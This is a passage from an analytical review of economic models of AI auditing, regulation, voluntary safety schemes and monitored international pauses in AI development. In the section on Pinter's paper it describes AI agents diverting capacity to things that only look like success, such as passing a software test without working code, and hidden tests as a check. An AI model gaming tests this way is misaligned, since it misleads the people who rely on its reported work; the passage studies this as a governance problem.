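That conclusion depends on developers seeing the quality of the audit in advance. If they could not, the market would work like the inspection game, and auditors would invest as long as 0.6 × bounty × share of unsafe firms was at least 1. A bounty of 10 could then hold violations to about 17 per cent, and a bounty of 20 to about 8 per cent. But it is difficult to hide an audit's quality from the audited company, since the company sees who turns up and what they ask for.

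Paying auditors unless they miss a violation works better because it rewards deterrence. When developers are conditional, a good auditor keeps its payment of 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2, while a poor auditor lets them race and loses the payment. Any payment above 1, the difference in cost between good and poor auditing, makes good auditing worthwhile.

Good auditors don't take over completely. Once some developers are safe out of habit, a poor auditor has no violations to miss and earns 1.2, compared with 0.2 for a good auditor. Auditors become complacent, some developers start racing again, and the market moves back and forth. If the two kinds of payment are mixed, the benefits survive when bounties make up 10 per cent of the money but disappear at 20 per cent. Vigilant payments also work less well with 10 developers than with 50, because the developers' behaviour becomes more erratic.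 This is a problem for AI because only a few companies build the most capable models.

The greatest weakness is that somebody has to discover what the auditor missed. Bova says that the government must monitor AI incidents, but puts no price on this and assumes that it always succeeds. Suppose it discovers only a fraction m of missed violations. A poor auditor then keeps its payment with probability 1 − m, and good auditing pays only if

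payment > 1/m

The payment must exceed 2 if the government finds half of the missed violations, and 10 if it finds a tenth. So the government still needs some verification of its own, and the worse that verification is, the more it must pay auditors for the same result. It can wait for accidents and leaks to reveal the auditors' failures, which is cheaper than inspecting, but it then learns of them after the harm.

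### Too much safety

Outside the dilemma zone, good auditors can slow firms that society would prefer to go fast. Bova calls this overregulation, and it makes very high detection rates undesirable in the model. A detection rate of about 60 per cent brings the firms' choices closest to society's. With the same payoffs, a rate of 90 per cent would keep firms from racing even where racing produced three times as much value. Larger payments have a similar drawback because they keep good auditors at work in markets where firms will race regardless.

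Bova also compares private auditors with a government regulator that catches violations equally often and never relaxes. The regulator removes all unsafe behaviour from the dilemma zone, while private auditors leave some. But it also keeps punishing firms outside the zone, where many private auditors would stop because the work no longer pays. Bova concludes that private auditors balance these two dangers better when the government doesn't know how risky a technology is.

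The case for audits depends heavily on how the model counts harm. In the basic version, the unsafe firm loses its prize if there is a disaster, and nobody else is harmed. If skipping precautions makes firms four times as fast, society prefers racing up to a 75 per cent risk of disaster. Bova uses large language models as an example, with a risk of around 50 per cent and a fourfold speed advantage, and finds that audits would mostly bring overregulation. Few people would accept a 50 per cent risk for that gain in speed if the disaster could harm them too.

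Bova also averages results as if every speed advantage from 1 to 5 and every risk from 0 to 100 per cent were equally likely. Society prefers racing in about 60 per cent of these combinations, and only about 27 per cent fall in the dilemma zone. A regulator that is always strict will therefore do poorly on average, because it also restricts racing where society prefers it. When Bova adds harm to outsiders, audits become much more valuable, and overregulation stops being an important concern once that harm is large enough. The case for private auditors over a strict regulator is therefore strongest for technologies whose failures hurt mainly their makers.

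### Regulators that would rather not enforce

Bova assumes that the government does its job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Members of each group copy their more successful peers.

A regulator receives funding of 4 when a user adopts the system, whether or not it enforces anything. Enforcement costs it c, and punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5. If x is the share of users who adopt and y the share of developers who are safe, enforcing changes the regulator's payoff by

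−c − 0.5 × x × (1 − y)

This is negative for any positive c, so regulators never enforce. Raising the fine on developers does not help, because the fine does not appear in the formula. In Tsebelis's inspection game, larger fines left the violation rate unchanged because inspectors inspected less often. In this model, nobody inspects whatever the fine. Users still adopt the system, but only if even an unsafe version is of some use to them.

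Alalawi and colleagues first try rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers. If the reward exceeds the cost of punishment by 1.5, enforcement costs 0.5, and all users adopt, regulators gain from enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe. They then start enforcing and developers switch to safe products, which removes the reason to enforce, and unsafe products return. The simulations repeat this cycle indefinitely. This is the same problem as with Bova's bounty, although here it produces recurring enforcement instead of a collapse.

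The other remedy is to let users see each regulator's reputation and refuse any system whose regulator has a bad one. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its funding. If all users behave this way and all developers are safe, enforcement brings in 4 and costs c, so it breaks even at c = 4. Consistent with this, safe development and trust take hold in the simulations at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5.

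How many users have to be this careful? Suppose that a share d of them check the regulator's reputation and the rest adopt the system regardless. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses only 4 × d, so it enforces when

d > c/4

One careful user in eight is enough when enforcement costs 0.5, but three in four have to be careful when it costs 3. Expensive enforcement therefore needs an unusually attentive public. In the model, users learn a regulator's reputation without effort, although judging whether a regulator tests AI models properly is hard even for specialists. The remedy also doesn't work on an agency whose budget doesn't depend on how many people use AI.

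Careful users can lose out when enforcement is expensive and an unsafe system would still be of some use. No regulator finds it worthwhile to approve the product, so these users turn it down even though it would have benefited them. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models trust as checking less often in repeated interactions between users and developers, rather than as a single decision to adopt. The incentives on both sides can then allow AI companies to shift growing risks onto their users.

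### An auditor that counts fines as income

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor choose how much to check, whereas in the models discussed so far the auditor either checks well or doesn't. More checking raises both the chance of detection and the cost of the audit. The rule being enforced gives people in the EU and China the right to have their personal data deleted. If a company has trained a model on the data, deleting the original file is not enough, because the model still contains traces of it. Machine unlearning is a set of methods for removing those traces without retraining the model from scratch.

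The company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data. A number ε measures how much influence remains, with zero meaning that the model is statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so the company would like a high ε. The auditor runs m tests at a cost of k each, and finds a violation if any test fails. Its chance of detection is

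1 − e^(−mε)

More tests raise this chance, and so does worse behaviour by the company. If the fine is F and the auditor counts it as income, the best number of tests is

m = (1/ε) × ln(Fε/k)

when ε is greater than k/F, and zero otherwise. With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per test, the auditor responds as follows.

| Remaining influence, ε | Number of tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 0 | 0 |
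| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

The auditor ignores small violations because finding them would cost more than the fine would bring in. It runs the most tests for moderate violations and needs fewer for blatant ones.

As deletion requests increase, full compliance does more damage to the AI model, so the company deletes less thoroughly and its violations become easier to find. If fines are high and requests are already numerous, the auditor tests less but detects more violations than before. Fewer inspections are therefore not always a sign of neglect. Lin and colleagues point out that China, which has steep fines, has reduced its audits, while the Netherlands and Sweden have increased theirs, but many other explanations could also fit this contrast.

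Lin and colleagues say that the auditor cares about compliance as well as fines. But when the company can't see the number of tests in advance, that number can't influence whether the company complies, so the auditor considers only fines and costs when choosing it. If the auditor didn't count fines as income, its best choice would be to run no tests.

Announcing the number of tests in advance always makes the auditor better off. In the general theory, this kind of commitment by the inspector removed violations. Here, an auditor that cares enough about its net income announces fewer tests, saves money, collects more in fines and accepts weaker deletion. Lin and colleagues describe announced audits as more cost-effective, which is true for the auditor, but people who asked for their data to be deleted may be worse off.

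The evidence for the model is also thin. Lin and colleagues checked their formula for lost accuracy on a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 parameters, trained on 1,000 images. They did not observe any auditor or company responding to incentives. They also assume that the tests' errors are independent, and they count a company as guilty if it fails even one test. If each test had a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, a conventional upper limit in statistics, a company that had removed everything would still fail at least one of seven tests about 30 per cent of the time.

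### What the EU's fine ceiling requires

These models place no upper limit on the fine, but the EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the fine is capped, deterring a violation requires a minimum probability of detection.

Suppose a violation would gain a provider 2 per cent of its turnover, and that it forfeits the gain and pays the maximum fine if the regulator catches it. As in the inspection game, the detection probability p has to reach the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the fine:

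p = 2/(2 + 3) = 40 per cent

If an audit finds an existing violation 60 per cent of the time, as Bova assumes, the regulator has to audit the provider in two periods out of three to deter violations. If an audit finds fewer than 40 per cent of violations, even auditing it in every period will not deter this provider, and the law does not allow a larger fine.

| Gain from the violation, as a share of turnover | Detection needed if the provider forfeits the gain | Detection needed if it keeps the gain |
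|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14% | 17% |
| 1% | 25% | 33% |
| 2% | 40% | 67% |
| 3% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 77% | Deterrence impossible |

Forfeiture matters more as the gain grows. A provider that gets to market early by skipping tests may keep its customers after paying the fine. In that case, even if the provider is certain to be caught, the fine deters only gains of up to 3 per cent of turnover.

The €15 million alternative applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is 15 per cent of turnover, so a detection probability of about 12 per cent is enough to deter a violation that would gain it 2 per cent of turnover. The fine is a much weaker deterrent when a small company is racing for a large prize. If a violation would bring the company €1 billion, the regulator would have to catch it more than 98 per cent of the time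 to deter it.

False accusations also raise the required detection rate. If an honest provider has a 10 per cent chance of paying the maximum fine, the rate in the main example has to rise from 40 to 46 per cent.

All these figures also assume that the regulator imposes the maximum fine whenever it finds a violation. Enforcement of EU data protection law gives some reason to doubt this. Lin and colleagues cite a figure of 1.3 per cent for the share of investigations between 2018 and 2023 that ended in a fine, and say that authorities later reduced many of those fines. Some of the companies investigated had presumably done nothing wrong, so this share is not the chance that a violator is fined. If that chance were 1.3 per cent, the maximum fine would deter only gains below about 0.04 per cent of turnover.

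### Voluntary schemes

Unlike a law, a voluntary scheme binds only the companies that choose to join it. According to Bova, Han and colleagues found in 2022 that voluntary safety agreements could make firms safer without overregulation, provided that somebody punished firms that broke them. The threat of punishment also affects which firms join.

Take an invented scheme in which membership is worth 10 to a developer, perhaps because customers prefer members. Following the rules costs 3. A member that cheats in secret saves the 3 and gains another 2. The scheme penalises a cheat with probability p, and an honest member with probability a. If the penalty is F, the deterrence and participation conditions are

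(p − a) × F ≥ 5

7 − a × F ≥ 0

Suppose that p is 50 per cent and a is 10 per cent. The penalty must then be at least 12.5 to deter cheating and at most 70 to keep honest members. Above 70, an honest developer expects to lose more from false accusations than it gains from membership, so it stays out. Raising p to 90 per cent lowers the minimum penalty to 6.25 and leaves the maximum at 70. Better detection therefore deters cheats without the larger penalties that can drive honest members away.

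This difference is due entirely to false accusations. If the scheme never accused an honest member, the upper limit would disappear and a large penalty would not harm honest members. Reducing false accusations relaxes both conditions.

Detection loses some of its advantage when members have to pay for it. Suppose that a detection probability of p costs each member k × p, so that k is the price of certain detection. Deterring cheats then involves a trade-off between expensive detection and large penalties, which honest members sometimes pay by mistake. The penalty that leaves honest members best off, while still deterring cheats, is √(5k/a), provided the detection probability it requires is no more than 100 per cent.

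| Price of certain detection, k | Best penalty | Detection probability | Honest member's net gain | Share of the industry that must join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 100% | 6.4 | 36% |
| 5 | 15.8 | 42% | 3.3 | 67% |
| 10 | 22.4 | 32% | 1.5 | 85% |
| 15 | 27.4 | 28% | 0.02 | Nearly all |
| 20 | 31.6 | 26% | −1.3 | Scheme fails |

The break-even price is about 15. As detection becomes more expensive, the scheme uses fewer checks and heavier punishments, as Becker would advise, but honest members gain less.

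The last column also assumes that the value of membership grows in proportion to the share of the industry that joins, reaching 10 when everyone has joined. If detection is free, the scheme can sustain itself once 36 per cent of developers are members. If detection costs 10, it needs 85 per cent, so a few large companies could prevent it from ever starting. A government that paid for detection would remove this obstacle, at least while it kept paying.

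### Companies that check their own AI

Developers and their customers also pay for verification when no regulator requires it, because they want to know whether their AI systems work as intended. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) examines whether companies buy the right amount of verification for their own AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

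In the model, each company gives an agent some computing capacity. The agent uses part of it for productive work and diverts the rest to something that only looks like success, such as passing a software test without writing software that works. Verification, such as running hidden tests, makes diversion less rewarding for the agent. As the total capacity diverted by all agents grows, a disaster that hits every company at once becomes more likely.

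Pinter finds that without the shared risk, companies buy too much verification, although one might expect them to buy too little because each ignores the protection it gives to others. A company that verifies more gets more useful work from its agent and hires more people to go with it. When all companies do this, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which weakens the agents' reason to do it. Each company takes wages as given, so it expects more from verification than it will get. People would be better off if all companies cut verification slightly.

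When the risk is shared, verification also makes a common disaster less likely, and companies ignore that benefit. They may then buy too much or too little verification, depending on whether the ignored benefit or the effect on wages is larger. In Pinter's model, the supply of labour is fixed, so any increase in demand raises wages. If wages did not respond, companies facing a shared risk would always buy too little.

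Pinter does not estimate which case is closer to reality. His illustrative risk values come from twelve assessments by four AI language models, and none of them concerns the price of verification. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect too little checking. They argue that automation keeps getting cheaper while verification is limited by human time, so companies will find it profitable to deploy unchecked systems.

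Pinter's firmest result is that moving a little money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare, starting from the amounts companies would choose for themselves. This holds whenever the shared risk is present and companies' own choices have not already eliminated diversion. Better control makes up for the lost capacity, so useful output stays about the same while agents divert less. In this model, a rule that only required more checking could do harm, but one that also held back spending on new capacity would not, provided the change was small.

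## Models of agreements between rival states

No authority can fine a powerful state for breaking a treaty the way a government can fine a developer for breaking its rules. The other parties can usually do little except stop complying themselves, which helps them only if they discover the violation early enough. An agreement between states therefore depends on whether the parties get evidence of a violation and how quickly they get it. Several well-known models of AI races leave out the work of obtaining that evidence.

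### Races in which information is free

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that gives every team a payoff of 0. A team gets 1 if its own system works and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

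Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know more or less about each other. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Range of capability, µ | Enmity, e | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19% | 23% |

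In every row, disaster is least likely when teams do not know whether they are ahead, because they then have less reason to take risks with safety. If both teams can see that they are close, the leader has to reduce its precautions to stay in front. At e = 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because at any higher level a rival that dropped all its precautions would overtake it. At a safety level of 0.3, the leader's system causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time.

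Seeing a rival's capability can still be safer than seeing only one's own, as in the third row. When capabilities are low, teams that can't see each other all take large risks, but a leader that can see it is far ahead can take less risk.

In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A state's chance of winning is

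1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is its score minus its rival's, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 99 per cent of the time at m = 10. Cutting corners pays more when the race is decisive, so risk is generally higher at high values of m. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In the case they plot, the switch comes at about m = 6.

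Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claims, but the Soviet Union had no such lead to prove. More simply, the United States would have had less reason to hurry if it could have counted Soviet missiles.

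Both models take what the players know as given. No player spends resources to learn about a rival, and there is no agreement to break. An inspector checking whether a state has kept to a treaty would probably also learn about its capability. If the treaty later collapsed, two states that had learned they were close might race harder than if they had not known. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

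RAND has since published two models of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If the advantage of arriving first outweighs the perceived risks, the countries are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the basic version, each country chooses once without knowing the other's choice, so monitoring has no role.

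Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a more pessimistic model, in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make matters worse. Root finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes cumulative dangers to both countries, such as the spread or misuse of AGI. None of these additions is a monitoring cost, though two states that agreed to cooperate would each want to know whether the other was keeping to the agreement.

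### A pause that the parties must pay to monitor

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assigns a cost to monitoring and asks how long two states could sustain a pause in AI development. In his main example, one state is six months ahead of the other. During the pause, both stop research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research. Either can break out by secretly resuming the forbidden research.

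In Gan's model, each state values survival at 1 and strategic control over AI at 4. Each expects half of that control if both pause or both advance. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the state |
|---|---|---|
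| Cooperate: both states pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Break out: it advances and its rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both states advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wait: it pauses while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, advancing pays more whatever the rival does, as in the invented treaty on training runs. Both states therefore race and get 1.0.

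With monitoring, the states first agree on an intensity m, the expected number of findings per month against a state that is cheating, and each pays for it up front. If a state breaks out, findings arrive at random at that rate. If a finding arrives within the response window of w months, the other state can restart its own programme, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because an honest state that kept waiting would get only 0.6.

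The chance that no finding arrives in time is exp(−m × w). To deter a breakout, the average payoff from attempting one must be no higher than the payoff from complying:

exp(−m × w) × 3.2 + (1 − exp(−m × w)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

A state has paid for monitoring whether it complies or cheats, so the price drops out. Rearranging gives exp(−m × w) ≤ 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms then gives the least monitoring that deters:

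m ≥ 0.383 / w

The number 0.383, the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5, measures how tempting a breakout is. If the window is half as long, findings have to arrive twice as fast.

The participation condition sets an upper limit. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so a state will not pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. If one unit of monitoring intensity costs each state η, the most they will pay for is

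m ≤ 1.5 / η

Gan's baseline sets the verification cost, η, at 27. At the start of the pause, the response window is 12 months, so deterrence requires about 0.032 findings a month. Monitoring is worthwhile for the states up to about 0.056 findings a month, so the pause is possible, but monitoring uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each state gains from it. The required and maximum rates are equal at the break-even verification cost, η = 1.5 × w/0.383, where w is the response window in months. For a 12-month window, the break-even cost is 47.

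### Why the pause runs out of time

The response window depends on how soon a cheating follower would catch up with the leader. In Gan's example this takes 12 months, even though the follower is only six months behind. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's discoveries. As the gap closes, there is less to absorb, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research.

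A pause freezes this gap in capability, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months but research capacity doubles only every year, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that breaks out a year into the pause therefore starts with the same capability but twice the research capacity. It catches up sooner, so its rival has less time to discover the breakout and respond. The table shows how the requirements change, and its last column applies the break-even formula to Gan's windows.

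| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Break-even unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 47 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 40 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 34 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 28 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 22 |

At a unit cost of 27, the states can sustain the pause only until month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. After that, some level of monitoring would still deter a breakout, but it would cost the states more than the pause is worth to them.

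If the unit cost is halved to 13.5, a window of 3.45 months is enough and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. Just over four of the planned 36 months then remain, so the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed, and Gan's game no longer applies. If the unit cost doubles to 54, the states need a window of 13.8 months. The window is only 12 months even on the first day, so the pause never begins.

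The last workable date depends on speed as well as price. If the honest state needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. The date is also month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six. A treaty that also slowed the growth of each side's chip stock would make the date later, but the verifier would then have to count chips too.

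Gan also considers a treaty that commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes the pause safer without changing how fast a cheat could catch up. In his example, the risk of catastrophe during the pause falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which makes cooperation more valuable and a breakout less tempting. The pause then lasts until month 25.5. The commitment lengthens the pause as long as verifying the safety research raises the unit cost by less than about 27 per cent.

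### Rivals of nearly equal strength

In Gan's model, an agreement is harder to reach between similar countries. A follower with as much research capacity as the leader doesn't depend on the leader's discoveries, so its progress doesn't slow as it closes the gap. Starting six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. It needs less than six months because its computers are now more powerful than the leader's were at the same stage. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The states would never agree to pay for that much monitoring at a unit cost of 27, but they would at half that cost, at least at the start.

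If the two states are equal in capability as well, whichever breaks out is ahead immediately, and no amount of monitoring can deter it. A pause is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. If a state must gain 12 months' worth of normal full-speed progress before its lead matters, the pause can last until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, the states cannot sustain a pause at all.

Equal stakes, by contrast, can help. If the leader expects to win 55 per cent of the control in an open race, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, and the last workable date moves earlier, from month 18.9 to month 10.8. A large gap in capability gives the states time to respond but may weaken the follower's interest in the agreement. Gan does not link the two effects, so his model can't show how wide a gap is best.

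*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a different kind of pact, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The size of the gap between them matters here too, because when leadership is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of gap.

### Deterrence and assurance

The least monitoring that deters a breakout would catch only 32 per cent of attempts in time. This is enough because a state loses 1.5 if its attempt fails and gains only 0.7 if it succeeds. But if a state tried anyway, it would have a 68 per cent chance of success.

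Governments might want more than this. Deterrence works by making a breakout unattractive to the rival, whereas assurance means that a breakout would probably fail even if the rival attempted it. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to β, Gan gives the requirement

m ≥ ln(1/β) / w

The figures below come from applying this formula to a 12-month window. The third column compares the required monitoring with the 0.056 findings a month that the states would pay for at a unit cost of 27.

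| Tolerated chance that a breakout succeeds | Findings per month needed | Multiple of what the states would pay for | Unit cost at which they would pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (enough to deter) | 0.03 | 0.6 | 47 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 1.04 | 26 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 2.4 | 11 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

Limiting a breakout's chance of success to 5 per cent would take about 0.25 findings a month, 4.5 times what the states would pay for. For them to pay for that rate, the unit cost would have to fall from 27 to 6. Even if the states spent on monitoring everything they gained from the pause, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

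The gap between deterrence and assurance matters mainly because governments do not know their rivals' payoffs exactly. If a breakout were worth 4.0 to the rival instead of 3.2, deterring it would require a 50 per cent chance of catching it, and the states would not pay for that at a unit cost of 27. A government that had bought just enough monitoring to deter a rival with a payoff of 3.2 would then think itself safe while its rival had good reason to cheat. A legislature deciding whether to ratify the treaty would probably ask how likely a breakout was to succeed, and an answer of 68 per cent would be hard to defend.

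### What the dates depend on

Gan presents his dates as illustrations, and they change a great deal when the assumptions change. The values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence, and the unit cost of 27 does not correspond to any sum of money. The useful part of the result is how the quantities relate to each other. For example, the monitoring needed to deter is inversely proportional to the window.

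A higher risk of catastrophe can make a pause harder to sustain. For the timing of AI progress, Gan uses a scenario in which a race between the two countries carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, twice the figure in his payoffs. If governments believed the higher figure, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by restarting the race. The leader's threat to restart it would not be believable, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. At a unit cost of 27, the states could then sustain the pause only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

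A much safer race can also make a pause hard to sustain. When Gan lowers the risk of a race to 28 per cent, the threat to race is believable from the start, but avoiding the race is worth less. The pause then lasts only about three days at a unit cost of 27, and 5.3 months at half that cost. Cheap monitoring is of limited use if the parties gain little from the agreement in their own view, or fear a race too much to enforce it.

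Gan also assumes that every finding is true. If a false finding instead had a 10 per cent chance of restarting the race during an honest pause, with everything else unchanged, complying would be worth 2.35 before monitoring costs. The states would then have to catch 39 per cent of breakouts to deter them, up from 32, and the break-even unit cost at the start would fall from 47 to about 33. More intensive monitoring would probably also produce more false findings, which would lower the break-even cost further.

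Each state in the model pays up front, so the states also have the commitment that made inspection much more effective in the general theory. A real treaty body, however, would need to have its budget renewed every few years.

Even when both conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as it did in the invented treaty. Monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each state will cooperate only if it expects the other to do so.

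Finally, Gan assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a paused leader. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day gets ahead for a time, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If reaching that level first were all that mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive, and the 18.9-month limit would not follow.

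### When inspection exposes a state to attack

Gan's monitoring cost covers resources such as money and staff, but leaves out the harm that transparency can do to a state's security. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) concentrates on what inspection exposes, and treats the inspectors' budget as negligible beside the cost of arming or war. The budgets of existing treaty bodies can help to test that judgement.

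In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and another wants to stop it. The second state can respond to arming, or to the fear of it, with an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The two can avoid these outcomes with a deal in which the first state refrains from arming and the second offers it better terms in their disputes. The deal must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that inspectors are likely enough to detect cheating to deter it. The security requirement is that they do not learn so much that their government would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal.

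An invented example shows how the requirements can conflict. Peace is worth 10 in total, which the two states can divide as they like. The inspected state could get 3 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The inspecting state could get 4 by attacking if its inspectors had seen nothing. A deal must give each state at least what it could get by breaking it. The inspected state therefore needs at least 3, which leaves at most 7 for the inspecting state, so the deal fails if inspection raises the value of an attack above 7.

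Suppose that inspectors must detect 60 per cent of violations to deter cheating. If every ten percentage points of detection reveal secrets worth 0.4 to an attacker, inspection at that level raises the value of an attack to 6.4, and a deal is possible. If every ten points reveal secrets worth 0.8, the value rises to 8.8. Inspectors could then safely detect only about 37 per cent of violations, which is too few to deter cheating.

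A bigger budget would not help in that case. More inspectors and more frequent visits would detect more violations, but they would also reveal more secrets to the rival, which is what causes the harm. Compensation cannot solve the problem either, because the two states' alternatives to the deal are together worth 11.8 and peace gives them only 10 to share. The inspecting state could promise not to use what it learned, but nothing would enforce that promise once it had the information.

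Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed no such secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no more than if it had armed without a deal, because its rival would respond just as quickly. Both states could therefore save the cost of an arms race without extra risk. This conclusion depends on monitoring being almost free. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring can prevent a deal even when there are no secrets to protect.

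A real AI treaty would face both limits. To combine the two models roughly, suppose that security concerns allow no more than 0.04 findings a month in Gan's example. Deterrence then requires a window of at least 9.6 months, and the window shrinks below that between the sixth and twelfth months of the pause. Halving the unit cost from 27 to 13.5, which would have added almost 13 months in the original model, adds nothing here because the states could already afford more monitoring than they were willing to permit.

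### Evidence from past arms control

Coe and Vaynman support their theory with three groups of negotiations. The rivalries behind them account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors most often at presidential palaces and at sites belonging to its Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding the country's weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet senior US officials took its refusal to open these sites as a sign of guilt. They made the same error as a buyer who assumes that every seller who offers no proof of quality has a bad product, even when proof is expensive. Iraq did plan to resume the programmes once sanctions ended,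 so American suspicion had some basis.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them without anyone's permission. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how short of military supplies it was. The cabinet worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

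The records of these discussions are better evidence than the outcomes alone, because they show governments weighing the value of inspection against the risk of exposure. A 1951 CIA report described this dilemma. But case studies can't establish how often such treaties would have failed for other reasons. Earlier writers put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home object to a treaty because the monitoring its parties will accept is too weak, so the political problem begins with the exposure of secrets. Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role in a more recent book, *Enemies in Agreement*. According to New Books Network, she argues that uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

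Scholars also disagree about whether more access would have let inspectors prove that Iraq had no hidden programme. Coe and Vaynman cite Debs and Monteiro, who argue that inspectors could not have proved this. They reply that the Iraq Survey Group later did so at modest cost. However, the group worked after an invasion had removed the government, and such a proof may require that much access.

### Ways to reduce the exposure

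A different kind of inspection may reduce the security cost, which more ordinary inspections cannot remove. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but later realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The treaty that followed allowed more limited inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor checked whether missiles leaving the site were of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Privacy-preserving equipment for AI workloads is similarly meant to check compliance without revealing sensitive details.

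A neutral inspector could report whether a state had complied and keep everything else secret. Both sides would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it. The experience in Iraq makes this harder to believe.

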